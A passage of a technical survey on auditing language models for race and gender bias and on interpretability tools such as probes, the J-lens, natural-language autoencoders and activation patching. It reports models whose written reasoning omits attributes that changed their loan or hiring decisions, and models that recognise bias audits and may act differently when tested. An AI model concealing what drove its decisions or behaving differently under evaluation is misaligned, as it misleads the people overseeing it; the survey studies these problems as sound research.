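so the gap of 0.03 is about 1.3 standard errors. If the model treated both groups alike, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in roughly 18% of such audits. With 10,000 applications per group the standard error falls to 0.0071. The same gap is then 4.2 standard errors, and chance is no longer a believable explanation.

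The 95% confidence interval for the smaller audit runs from −1.4 to 7.4 percentage points. Because it includes zero, the auditor would report no significant difference, but it also includes a gap of seven points. A null result therefore excludes only differences outside the interval and does not prove independence.

Auditors can estimate the gap more precisely with the same number of prompts by sending each application twice, once with each name. Pairs in which the model makes the same decision cancel out. If the model favours one group in $b$ of $n$ pairs and the other group in $c$, the gap is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{b+c}/n$ when there is no real difference. Most of these audits use some form of McNemar's test to check whether $b$ and $c$ differ by more than chance would explain.

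### Hiring decisions in fourteen models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a paired audit using about 6,000 real US job postings. They wrote pairs of candidate profiles that were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each of 14 models judged 24,024 such pairs, answering "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone screen.

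GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names. It accepted only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names, and seven favoured Black names at the 1% significance level. The table gives results for five of the models, where a positive gap means an advantage for White names. The last column, calculated from the counts that Gao and colleagues report, gives the share of pairs in which the two candidates got different answers.

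| Model | Gap in points (95% interval) | Only White accepted | Only Black accepted | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.16 (−0.61 to 0.27) | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | 193 | 354 | 2.3% |

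Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between model generations and suggest that later training to align models with human preferences caused it. That's possible, but the experiment doesn't test the cause, and its older generation is a single model, which accepted 91% of all candidates. The gender results appear to show a similar reversal. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most of the newer models favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku favoured them most, by 5.80 points.

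The row for gpt-oss-120b is the most relevant to independence. The model's answer changed with the name in 2,803 pairs, but the changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled, so the average gap is indistinguishable from zero. Each change still violates a definition of fairness that compares the same application under two names, although the average might reassure an employer worried about group averages.

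Some of those changes may be noise. Gao and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the software choose the most probable token every time, and they treat the answers as deterministic. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical outputs. Sending every prompt twice would show how often the answer changes when the prompt stays the same, and swapping one White name for another would show how often it changes when the name is different but the race is not. Without both checks, one can't say how many of the 2,803 changes were due to race.

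### A null result with stated limits

Earlier audits had reached contradictory conclusions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites one study in which advice across 42 prompt templates was worst for Black women, and another, with 750,000 prompts, in which recommendations on hiring and pay favoured names typical of White women. Vohra and Ravikiran tested one proposed explanation, that the answer depends on the format of the question. Lukk's 2026 study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side.

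Vohra and Ravikiran tested name swaps in hiring, lending and medical triage. They put 40 names on 12 profiles per domain and used 40,726 requests to have five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rate the applicants, accept or reject them, and rank them in groups of four. None of the 36 comparisons planned in advance was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Without a correction, 36 tests at the 5% level would produce about two false alarms on average. In the hiring decisions, the difference between Black and White names was −0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2.

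This null result is unusually informative because it comes with an equivalence test, in which the experimenters choose an effect large enough to matter and check whether the data exclude it. They chose the effect from the charity study, 0.067 positions in a ranking. After 12,000 additional hiring slots, they could limit any penalty in the hiring rankings to 0.052 positions, which excludes an effect of that size. In lending and triage the limits were 0.132 and 0.232, so a penalty as large as the one in the charity study could have gone unnoticed.

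They also planted known disparities in the triage rankings to test whether the analysis would find them. It estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller gap included zero, so the method can miss effects of the size in dispute.

Several of their other findings are reasons for caution about the method. The models always ranked the four candidates as equal when only the names differed, but they also did so when only a detail such as a hobby differed, so the ties are weak evidence of fairness. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models called it a test of bias 89% of the time, compared with 2% when profiles of varying quality hid the comparison. An audit with obvious pairs may therefore measure how a model behaves when the prompt looks like an audit.

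Being listed first raised an applicant's ranking by 0.11 positions, an effect at least about as large as any demographic effect in the rankings. A change of wording had an effect of 0.01 points on Black applicants' ratings when measured on applications that both groups shared. It had at first seemed to lower them by 0.32 points, but Vohra and Ravikiran noticed that the two groups had been paired with different applications.

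### Comparing whole texts

*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) presents CAFFE, a framework that compares full responses, so it can be used on summaries or advice, which have no "yes" or "no" to count. It starts from 1,508 stereotypes in an existing dataset. For each one, GPT-4o mini writes pairs of prompts that name different groups, and the model under test answers both prompts in each pair. A pair fails if the similarity of its two answers is below a threshold, set at 0.9 in the main tests.

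Parziale and colleagues tried several measures of similarity on 10,858 pairs. GPT-4o mini failed 75% of the tests with latent semantic analysis, which compares texts through patterns of words that occur together, but at most 6.32% with a measure based on BERT's internal vectors. The model and the threshold were the same, so the difference comes entirely from the stand-in for $H$. Parziale and colleagues chose latent semantic analysis because it flagged the most failures, but without an independent record of which answers were unfair, a high count could equally mean many false alarms.

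Some of the paired prompts can reasonably get different answers. One pair asks how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men and of straight men, and a good answer to one question might be a poor answer to the other. Parziale and colleagues accept that some differences are appropriate and leave the final judgement to a human tester.

There is also no baseline for ordinary variation. Let $d$ measure how dissimilar two texts are, let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be separate responses to one prompt, and let $Y'_1$ and $Y'_2$ be responses to its counterpart. A fairer measure would be

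$$D = \mathbb{E}\,d(Y_1,Y'_1) - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,d(Y_1,Y_2) - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,d(Y'_1,Y'_2),$$

which subtracts the variation within each prompt from the variation between them. In CAFFE's question-answering test, GPT-4o mini's paired answers had an average similarity of 0.797, or a dissimilarity of 0.203. If two answers to the same question also differ by 0.203 on average, then $D$ is zero and the group made no measurable difference. If they differ by only 0.10, about half of the dissimilarity needs another explanation. Parziale and colleagues report no repeats of this kind, so their failure rates say little about how often the named group changed the answer.

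*Bias in the Tails* (2026) comes closer to the case of Maria's summary. Models wrote nearly a million summaries of 1,073 synthetic résumés under different names. The résumés covered 232 job titles and were paired with real job postings. The study attributes name-related bias mainly to evaluative framing, which would include calling Maria "pleasant" where Thomas is "confident." A test that checks only whether the summary gets her employment history right would miss this difference.

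### Training a model to respond consistently

Demir and colleagues found that ordinary training can increase the differences these swaps reveal, though a developer might also use training to remove them. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, a second model, the reward model, scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. When they gave a reward model identical responses to prompts that differed only in race or gender, it scored the responses an average of 0.24 higher when the prompt said "white" or "male".

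This constant advantage does no harm in the training method they used, which compares each response only with others to the same prompt. But a subtler preference for text that fits the group in the prompt does cause harm. Responses written for white users gained 0.331 from the switch to the white prompt, while responses written for black users gained only 0.153. Half the difference, about 0.09, is the bonus for fitting the group. Training therefore rewards the model for tailoring its answers to race, even when race is irrelevant.

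To counter this, Demir and colleagues trained versions of the small model Qwen3-4B with four corrections. The most literal one penalises any difference between the next-token probabilities under the two prompts. It did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but much worse on free text. When a white user asked how to reach a savings goal, the resulting model said race was irrelevant. It told a Black user the same thing, then recommended Black-led institutions and added claims about Black savers.

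This can happen partly because the text is long. If changing the group has a 0.5% chance of altering each token, the chance that it alters at least one of 300 tokens is $1-0.995^{300}$, or about 78%.

The most successful correction rewrites the responses for men to refer to women, then scores them under the woman's prompt alongside the responses the model wrote for her. It trains the model to close the gap in average score, and does the same in the other direction. This version got the highest ratings for consistency in open-ended answers, and general quality was about the same as with ordinary training.

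Those ratings are noisy, though. Three other language models supplied them, each looking at one response at a time and imagining how it would have read for the other group. Their agreement beyond chance was only 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect, partly because most scores were near the maximum. A measure that needs no judge is less encouraging. On a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, the gap between groups grew during training under every correction, only more slowly than without one. When the training also included prompts where race or gender matters, the gap ended at the same level as under ordinary training. Training for invariance reduced some kinds of dependence in this small model, but it did not produce independence. (Another approach edits the model's activations to reduce hiring bias, which the section "Studies of gender and race inside the model" covers.)

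### Choosing the facts outside the model

Okanović and colleagues draw a person's attributes from a statistical model of the population instead of letting the language model generate them. Their system, causally fair generation, builds the statistical model from survey data and a causal diagram. Suppose someone asks for a story about a 40-year-old woman, including her education, job and salary. The user says which effects of sex to remove and may keep some, such as a difference in salary that arises through education. The system adjusts the statistical model accordingly, draws the woman's education, job and salary from it, and instructs the language model to write a story around them.

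When the user removes every effect of the attribute, the authors can prove that

$$P_{\text{adapt}}(y \mid x, z) = P_{\text{rw}}(y \mid x_0, z) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Here $x$ is the person's sex, $z$ is background facts such as age, and $y$ is the attributes the system generates. $P_{\text{adapt}}$ is the adjusted distribution, $P_{\text{rw}}$ is the real population's distribution, and $x_0$ is a fixed reference value. Since $x$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, a person's sex cannot affect the generated attributes once $z$ is fixed. In tests with four language models and five combinations of dataset and outcome, the 95% interval for the remaining gap included zero in all 20 cases.

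This is a stronger claim of independence than any audit can support, but it holds only if the causal diagram is right, and only for the listed attributes. The prompt still identifies the person as a woman, so the language model could describe her differently, and Okanović and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee text free of stereotypes. The method achieves independence by not letting the language model choose the facts, so its success doesn't show how the model would have chosen them. It wouldn't help with Maria's application, because her education and work history are real and nobody may redraw them.

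### Whether models admit the influence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. An auditor could look there for the influence of a name, but might not find it even if the name changed the answer. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that written reasoning can leave out a feature of the prompt that changed the answer, and Anthropic reported in 2025 that reasoning models could use a hint in the prompt without mentioning it.

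Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked systematically for such omissions in seven models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model first reads a few applications, without seeing any decisions, and proposes attributes that might matter. The procedure then writes two versions of each application, one that adds or strengthens the attribute and one that removes or weakens it. It labels the attribute an "unverbalized bias" if the attribute shifts decisions significantly in one direction and the tested model cites it as a reason in at most 30% of the responses where the decision changed. A response that dismisses the attribute as irrelevant still counts as citing it.

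In the loan task, adding a single sentence about religious affiliation changed some of Claude Sonnet 4's decisions. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had changed. In one pair with identical finances, it described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Either financial explanation would have seemed plausible to someone who read only that version.

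The hiring results are of a similar size. Arcuschin and colleagues found unmentioned preferences for Black candidates or Black-sounding names of about 3 to 5 points in several models, and mostly preferences for women where gender had an effect, which agrees in direction with Gao and colleagues' results for newer models. The search also found a preference for Spanish speakers in QwQ-32B, which few auditors would have thought to look for. Models often did cite the attributes being tested, and the procedure then dropped those attributes. Only 67% of the reported biases had a 95% interval that excluded zero, so the smaller ones need replication.

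The rate of omission is harder to interpret than the bias. A shift of 3.7 percentage points across 2,500 applications is a net gain of about 93 approvals. If 193 decisions changed in favour of the minority applicant and 100 changed the other way, random variation could account for around 200 of the 293 changes. When a decision changed by chance, the model had no influence of religion to report. Each version got only one response, so nobody can tell which changes were random. The reasoning mentions religion so rarely that reading it is still a poor way to find this bias, but the rate of omission may overstate how often the reasoning concealed a real influence.

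Even when a model writes that it considered an applicant's religion, religion may have made no difference to its decision. Written reasoning may also be getting less useful for oversight, as "Interpretability in the study of deployed models" discusses for models from 2026.

Arcuschin and colleagues treat the written reasoning as an output to monitor and make no claim about the computation behind it. The sentence about religion might have raised approvals because the model represented the applicant as a member of a minority, because it associated religious membership with reliability, or because the application contained more personal detail. Further swaps could test some of these possibilities, for example by adding a sentence of the same length about a hobby. But different internal steps can produce the same decisions on every application tested, as with the two multiplication programs.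 The swaps show that Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions depended on the sentence in those applications, but not how the sentence affected them.

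## Studies that read the model's intermediate states

Claude Sonnet 4 computes many layers of activations between the sentence about religious affiliation and its loan decision. Researchers have developed several ways to convert these long lists of numbers into something a person can read, such as a yes or no, a ranking of words or a paragraph of English.

### Probes

Probes are the oldest of these methods. To build one that detects an applicant's gender, a researcher runs the language model on several thousand applications, records the residual stream $h_\ell$ at one layer and position for each, and stores it with the applicant's gender as a label. The language model's parameters stay fixed. Training changes only the probe, which in its simplest form computes

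$$\hat p = \sigma(w\cdot h_\ell + b),$$

where $w$ is a vector of learned weights, $b$ is a learned number and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training moves $\hat p$ towards 1 for women and towards 0 for men. The researcher then tries the probe on new applications, and an accuracy of 95% means that it gives the right gender for 95 in 100 of them. Barez and colleagues describe a wave of such studies between 2016 and 2019, which tested whether activations contain properties such as syntactic categories and sentence length.

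A probe may read a property that the model doesn't use, because probing layer $\ell$ doesn't involve any of the later layers. If a single number at layer $\ell$ carried gender and every later layer multiplied it by zero, the probe could be 100% accurate, yet changing that number would never change the output.

Low accuracy is inconclusive as well, because the model may still use gender in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. For example, a state might represent women by two numbers with the same sign and men by two numbers with opposite signs. No linear probe can separate these groups, but a later layer could with a simple nonlinear step.

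### Control tasks

A probe with many parameters of its own may also learn things that the language model never computed. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measure how much the probe itself contributes to the results by training the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels.

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows their recipe for parts of speech. It first gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so "walk" might become an adverb. It then relabels the whole corpus, so that "walk" is an adverb wherever it occurs. No grammar contains this rule, and a probe can learn it only by memorising words. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

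$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Suppose two probes predict, from the activations at first names, whether a name is typically a woman's. In the control task, a coin toss decides each name's label. A linear probe gets 93% on the real task and 58% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, is 35 points. A larger probe gets 95% and 90%, so its selectivity is only 5 points. The larger probe is more accurate on the real task, but it can learn almost any division of these names into two groups, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the model groups them by gender.

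Hewitt and Liang found a similar pattern in real probes for parts of speech. Linear probes were about as accurate as those with a hidden layer, and more selective. For a harder task, predicting which words depend on each other grammatically, the hidden layer improved accuracy. Redesigning the hidden-layer probes could make them more selective with little loss of accuracy, but dropout, the most popular way to constrain them, often didn't help.

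*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the reasoning behind control tasks. Its probe got 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the study by this measure, although another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that random labels don't guarantee that the activations lack the information needed for the control task. The state at "walk" almost certainly identifies the word "walk", so a high control score partly reflects what the state contains.

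A control is easier to interpret when it targets one suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a state taken from a model's written reasoning would help recover the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by reading only the position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat it, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A gender probe needs the same treatment. If most nurses in its training data are women, the probe may have learned to read occupation, and shuffling the gender labels within each occupation would show how much it reads beyond that. ("Studies of gender and race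 inside the model" covers what probes have found about demographic information.)

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A probe finds only the property that the researcher chose in advance, and it needs labelled examples. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs neither. It applies the model's output map to a middle layer as if that layer were the last:

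$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

Here "norm" is the usual rescaling, which the next example leaves out. Take a state of two numbers, (1.5, 0.5), and three candidate words, "she", "he" and "they", which correspond to the rows of $W_U$:

$$W_U h = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.5\\0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

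The softmax converts these scores into probabilities of 67% for "she", 9% for "he" and 24% for "they". A researcher can repeat the calculation at every layer to see where "she" becomes more likely than the alternatives.

The logit lens relies on the middle layers using the same coordinates as the last one. This is roughly true in late layers, because each layer only adds to the residual stream, but not in earlier ones. Suppose an early layer stores information as (0.5, 1.5), and later layers swap the two numbers, so the last layer stores the same information as (1.5, 0.5). Applied to the early layer, the logit lens gives scores of 1, 3 and 2 and ranks "he" first, even though the model's final prediction is "she".

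The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, adds a learned correction for each layer:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(M_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

Training adjusts the matrix $M_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. In the example, $M_\ell$ could swap the numbers back. But this objective rewards using any information that correlates with the final prediction. If texts about nurses usually continue with "she", the tuned lens can learn to predict "she" from the occupation at a layer where the model has not yet computed a pronoun.

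### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced the learned correction with one calculated from the model itself. Their question is how the final state would change if someone slightly changed the middle state. The answer is a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian, and the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses its average:

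$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The average covers every position $t$, every position $t'$ from there to the end, and a thousand texts. In the toy example the later layers only swap two numbers, so the Jacobian is the swap itself:

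$$J h = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\1.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5\\0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

"She" is back in first place. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

In a real network, the Jacobian differs from text to text. Averaging it across texts removes the effects specific to one prompt and keeps a state's general tendency to make the model write certain words, now or later. If "spider" ranks high, a state like this one tends to make the model write "spider", though it may not do so in this text. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes such information as "verbalizable", meaning the model does not output it but could if asked.

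To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts for which the model should need an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For a prompt with Mars as the intermediate concept and "red" as the answer, the J-lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red", but only word fragments in earlier layers. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network. In the early layers, the tuned lens's matrix was almost the identity, and the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

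The J-lens found the expected concepts more reliably than the logit lens and the tuned lens on all six sets of prompts, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. But it was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next word, and the tuned lens was the best. How well a lens predicts the output early is therefore a poor guide to whether it reveals the steps leading to that output.

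The J-lens has one vector for each vocabulary token, so it has no single entry for a concept that takes several tokens to name. "Prompt injection" shows up as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. The lens also doesn't show how the tokens it lists relate to each other. If "woman", "manager" and "pleasant" all rank high, the list doesn't show which person is the manager or whom the model would call pleasant. In roughly the first third of the network, the readings are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack verbalizable content or the lens fails to find it.

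### Turning a state into sentences

Longer descriptions can express what a list of words leaves out. Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced Patchscopes in 2024. It inserts an activation into a second prompt and lets the model continue from there. The second prompt might ask the model to describe whatever stands at a placeholder, and the researcher replaces the placeholder's activation with the one being studied. The method doesn't require training a separate decoder. But the model's reply might come from the words of the second prompt instead of the inserted activation. Researchers can test this by changing only the activation and keeping the second prompt fixed. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) applies a similar check to its own method, which ranks candidate phrases. It swaps the activation, keeps the candidates the same and tests whether the ranking changes.

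Language models answer questions about activations much better when they are trained to do so. LatentQA (Pan et al., 2024) trains a model to answer a question about an activation it receives as input. The correct answers come from the text that produced the activation, such as a system prompt (the developer's instructions that precede a conversation). Activation Oracles (Karvonen et al., December 2025) are models trained in this way to answer arbitrary questions about activations. Karvonen's team found that they answered better after first learning to reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation.

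The oracle, the model that answers the questions, never sees the original text. If it does better than someone who sees only the question, the information must have come from the activation. But suppose Maria's application mentions a women's chess club. The oracle could recover the club from the activation and infer her gender itself. Its answer would count as correct even if the original model had not inferred her gender, because the correct answer also comes from the text.

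*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) formally distinguishes what the monitored model processed from what the describing model worked out. It concludes that reading activations can work better than reading the transcript only where the activations contain information that the input doesn't, such as a secret that developers trained into the model.

### Natural-language autoencoders

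LatentQA needs training data for which someone knows the right answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement with a round trip. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

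$$\mathcal L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\big\|^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h).$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that bring the reconstruction closer.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so both copies first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. After this warm start, they already account for 30 to 40% of the variation among activations, and the full training raises the figure to between 60 and 80%. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the warm start is also meant to keep the two copies from settling on descriptions that the reconstructor can use but no person can understand.

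The loss doesn't require the description to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions of a passage about a dynasty may name a king whom the passage doesn't mention. They found that the general theme is more reliable than the details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. An outside test, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, adds that the text alone can't show even an absurd description to be false. If the text is a baking recipe and the description mentions dogs, the network probably did nothing related to dogs, but reading the recipe can't rule that out.

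Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a description matches something the model uses by editing the description. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it usually ended with "rabbit". The description of the model's state at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. The model then ended the line with words such as "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time. This is good evidence that the part about the rabbit corresponded to a plan in the model. The same description also mentioned a "Foolish poetry!" header that was not in the prompt, and the experiment is not evidence for that part.

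A description can identify a model's state without explaining it, so good reconstruction is weaker evidence than it looks. Chalnev independently developed a similar system whose descriptions were specific enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that simple linear probes were still better at classifying those activations.

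A later study tested whether the descriptions are only guesses about the prompt. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) describes adding and subtracting activations, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The verbalizer's descriptions of the results mostly named the target of the analogy and rarely the subtracted word. No prompt had produced these combined activations, so the verbalizer must have been responding to the activation values themselves.

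*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests for hidden attributes of a text, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. Qwen3-8B had to name these attributes from either the text or descriptions of 4 to 8 of its own activations. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. The descriptions therefore contain more than Qwen3-8B reports when it answers from the text alone. But a separately trained model writes the descriptions, and it may have inferred the native language from activations that represented only odd phrasing. The same doubt applies to another finding by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, that descriptions reveal a user's gender or occupation where the context implies it.

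### What happens when someone swaps the words in the J-lens

Gurnee and colleagues went further than reading, because a J-lens vector also gives a direction along which to change the state. For a source word $s$ and a target word $t$, let $v_s$ and $v_t$ be the J-lens vectors and $c_s$ and $c_t$ the amounts of each in the state. The intervention exchanges the two amounts and leaves everything else alone:

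$$h' = h + (c_t-c_s)\,v_s + (c_s-c_t)\,v_t .$$

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8", and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. To test whether this concept affects the answer, the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in a state can be swapped, so that 3 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" become 1 and 3. After this swap at every position, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "6". Across 50 such prompts, replacing the unspoken concept with a random alternative produced the answer that fits the replacement in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

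Swapping in the vector for "ant" might have worked only because that vector contained some of the vector for "6", which would push the answer directly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves and compared the depth at which each swap took effect. Swapping the unspoken concept worked about 17% earlier in the network, which is consistent with the model first identifying the animal and then looking up how many legs it has.

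They also tested whether the readable part of a state affects the model's answer more than the rest does. They define the J-space as the set of states that can be written as a combination of a few J-lens vectors, typically no more than 25, with no negative coefficients. For each unspoken concept, they built a direction without using the lens, by averaging the activations over prompts that imply the concept and subtracting the average for all concepts. They then split this direction into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held only 10 to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they held the J-space part at its original value.

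A further experiment removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. The strongest version reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice tests of knowledge. Accuracy on mathematical problems fell much less when the model could write out its working. Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that written steps replace some of what the J-space would otherwise have to hold.

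These results support the J-lens much more strongly than any reading could, but many swaps failed. One test checked whether a single vector serves many purposes, for example by exchanging France for China in questions about capitals, languages and continents. Only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Failures were most common where the original word had been weak in the lens, so the model may have stored those concepts elsewhere or in a form that no single token matches.

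### The comparison with a global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the J-space through global workspace theory, an account of conscious access in the brain. In that theory, many specialised processes run unconsciously and in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity that all of them can read. The J-space resembles this workspace in function. The model can report its contents, can to some extent bring a concept into it when instructed, and uses it for reasoning with intermediate steps. Its vectors also affect later parts of the network unusually strongly. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplifies them up to about ten times as much as random directions.

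Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the vectors and what the model reports is partly built in, because they selected the vectors for their effect on words. The vectors' role in silent reasoning did not follow from that selection, so it is the more informative result.

Dehaene and Naccache, who developed the brain version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux, commented on drafts of the study. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they call it a landmark but list differences from the brain's workspace. A brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity, whereas a transformer's forward pass runs once from first layer to last. The J-space shares its units with everything else the model represents, instead of having dedicated ones. It also seemed too large to them, with about 25 active vectors compared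 with the three or four items people can hold in mind.

In response to the last objection, Gurnee and colleagues ran a new experiment in which the model read long lists of unrelated words. Only about six of the words appeared in the J-lens at any moment, and one or two at any single layer. They also added a test of "ignition", the all-or-nothing entry into the workspace that the theory predicts, by blending the embeddings of two countries in varying proportions. In the early layers, the model's state changed gradually with the proportions, but from about 38% of the way through the network it settled near one country or the other.

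The study therefore shows that several functions of a workspace occur together in a few of Anthropic's models, but not that the models have the architecture of the brain's workspace. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences. In the same set of commentaries, the AI consciousness researchers Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long write that they remain very uncertain about experience in language models and about parts of the argument for a functional workspace. The J-lens's usefulness for explaining outputs doesn't depend on the answer to either question.

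### Readable words that the model does not use

One experiment in the study shows why a reading can mislead. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and asked it to name the language, answer a question that depended on it (such as naming an author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. The name of the language appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all four tasks.

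Then they replaced "Spanish" with "French". The model now labeled the passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. To continue the passage, the model must have used the information that it was in Spanish, but it didn't rely on the copy of that information that the J-lens displays. The pattern was nearly the same across eight passages.

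When a model continues a text with lines of fixed width, it has to keep track of how many characters it has written. No numbers appeared in the J-lens while Sonnet 4.5 did this, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared at twenty positions in one passage, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

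Suppose an auditor finds "woman" in the J-lens while a model summarises Maria's application. The model has represented her gender in a form that it could report, but that representation may not have influenced its choice of the word "pleasant". If "woman" never appears, her gender may still affect the choice of adjectives. Writing a summary is more like continuing a Spanish passage than naming its language, so any such influence might well bypass the J-space, although nobody has tested this for summaries. Probes and generated descriptions also show only what information is present at a step. To show that the model uses that information, researchers need an intervention such as activation patching, which replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from another.

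## Experiments that intervene on the model's internal parts

Activation patching measures how much one internal part contributes to the difference between two outputs. It needs two prompts that are alike except in one respect, such as "The panel interviewed Maria for the post and decided that" and the same sentence with "Thomas". Suppose each name is a single token, so that the positions line up, and the researcher wants to know why the model prefers "she" or "he" as the next word. The procedure has four steps:

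1. Run the model on the prompt with "Maria" (the clean run) and save its activations.
2. Run the model on the prompt with "Thomas" (the altered run).
3. Run the "Thomas" prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as one head's output at the last position, with the value saved from the clean run. The later layers then compute their values from the replacement.
4. Subtract the logit of "he" from the logit of "she" in each of the three runs and compare the results.

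If this logit difference $D$ is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the altered run and 2 in the patched run, the recovery score is

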